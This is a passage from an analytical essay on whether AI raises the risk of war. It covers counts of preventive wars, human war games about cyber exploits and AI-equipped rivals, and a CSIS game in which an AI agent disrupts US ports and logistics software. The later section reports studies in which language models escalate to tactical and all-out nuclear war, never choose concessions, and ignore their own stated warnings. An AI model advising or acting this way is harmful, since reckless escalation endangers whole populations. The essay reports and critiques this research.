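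Preventive wars seem to be much more common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 19 to 33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon were pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. Its definitions differ from Reiter's, so subtracting his three pre-emptive wars would not give an exact count of preventive ones. But even a rough comparison suggests that fear of future weakness has started far more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

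Even with AI, an open missile strike would have political consequences for the attacker, since everyone would know who had fired first. AI could reduce those consequences for a cyberattack that the attacker expects to deny. It could also leave leaders too little time to think about their allies. Meir had a morning to weigh her decision, whereas an automated defence system could fire within seconds, before any leader had considered American opinion.

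Preemption is also rare because the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the cost of war, as Fearon and Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* both argue. But an advantage too small to outweigh that cost can still make disputes harder to settle. Suppose war would cost each side a tenth of what they are fighting over. The bargains both sides would accept then span a fifth of the stake. If striking first rather than second would raise either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, that range shrinks to a twentieth. A small misjudgement about the other side's strength or resolve could then cause a war that historians would not call preemptive.

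Reiter's count is therefore good evidence that crises rarely end in preemption, but it may understate how much the fear of a surprise attack contributes to other wars. It also gives every war equal weight, although one of the three preemptive wars he found was the First World War. The most dangerous crises have been between nuclear powers, and there have been too few of those for a reliable count. No crisis has yet involved two armed forces that relied heavily on AI.

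### War games with human players

Researchers have used war games to fill this gap. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran one with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and elsewhere. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was thinking of using nuclear weapons first.

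The organisers assigned teams at random to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had an exploit against them. The third group faced both situations, and the fourth faced neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
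|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players did not respond to their own vulnerability by striking before they lost control of their weapons, although much of the literature had predicted they would. In the severe crisis, 48 per cent of those with only a vulnerability said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some said they were unsure whether their weapons would work. This supports Fearon's view that doubting one's own systems can discourage an attack.

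Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams did so. Half of the teams had an exploit, so if exploits had made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is less than one in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about three teams.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence among the players, who trusted their exploit and combined it with attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a similar warning about new technologies in general. But the players had some reason for their confidence, since the organisers had told them that the exploit had a high probability of success. Schneider and colleagues made it more powerful than any real one is likely to be. Their game therefore shows how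 people may act when they believe they can block retaliation, and AI raises the risk of a first strike to the extent that it encourages that belief.

Vulnerability did lead many teams to try to protect their deterrent by giving junior commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch. In the milder crisis, one team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system. In the same crisis, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it. If a team with such orders had faced a team with only an exploit, there would have been nearly an even chance of a cyberattack setting off a nuclear launch. But the game had no live opponent, so the teams never met, and players had no chance to calm a rival down.

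The game was about hacking and did not mention AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two games from early 2023 that did. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played a nuclear power defending an ally against a nuclear rival, which the organisers had scripted to keep escalating. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other did not.

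The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The main difference came in the third round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes. The uninformed players hit back harder with conventional weapons, hoping to end the war by escalating it. They also preferred to attack the rival's weapons, while the informed players were more interested in slowing its decision-making, though they worried about hitting data centres that also served civilians.

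CSIS treats the lack of other differences as evidence that AI does not inevitably cause escalation, but the sample is too small to support that. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would usually miss even a rise from 20 to 50 per cent in the share choosing an aggressive response. The one significant difference may also be due to chance, since CSIS made at least six comparisons and six carry about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for games that vary how much AI the rival has. Both groups in these games faced a rival with AI, so the results don't show how players would have acted against a rival without it.

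CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that members of two US House committees played on 21 July 2026. In a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, they defended the United States against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side.

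The American team spread its tokens widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then targeted the software and services that shipping companies depend on, which the Americans had left exposed, and finally the data used to schedule cargo. It aimed to delay American forces and create uncertainty when Washington had to decide whether to mobilise. A state with this aim would want to attack before the ships had sailed.

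The rules made it very effective to concentrate tokens on a few targets. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, an attacker that put six on each of five targets would win all five. The agent could also adapt to what the Americans had already defended. CSIS played the scenario once and focused on disruption, so the game offers little evidence about whether the United States would have answered with missiles. It suggests that the first strike in such a crisis might be against a port's computers, and that leaders might spend the first day arguing about whether the attack counted as a strike.

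### Simulated crises between language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle conflict. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

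Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 crises between two nuclear powers, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and told only that model about the change.

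Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

In the two accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program escalated both choices to all-out war. A state that goes just short of all-out war to frighten its rival has almost no room for error, unlike one that stays well below that level.

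Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a time limit and in all eight with one. Half of the 12 games with a deadline ended within two turns of it, some with a last-minute nuclear gamble by the losing side. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Still, a state could face similar pressure to strike if an exploit may stop working tomorrow or a rival seems about to gain an unbeatable advantage.

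The models also failed to act on their own warnings. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn. In about 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

These rates are far higher than any in the human games, but the games were too different for a fair comparison. Payne's models played for up to 40 turns against live opponents that also escalated, while Schneider's teams filled in one plan for each scenario. All of Payne's games also produced a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, so a model could win by destroying its rival in a war that any real government would regard as lost. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to decisions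 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Neither kind of experiment directly predicts what leaders would do. Human players know that nobody will die and that the game will end after three hours. Few of them have held power, and a president may be more cautious or more reckless than any of them. Language models have nothing at stake, and their choices depend on their training, the version used, and the roles and rules in their instructions.

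A government is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it decide, and these experiments did not test models as advisers. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for war games that study how people and machines make decisions together under pressure. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that such games should check whether the model recommends concessions. That crisis ended after the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey. An adviser that behaved like the models in Payne's games would have recommended neither concession.
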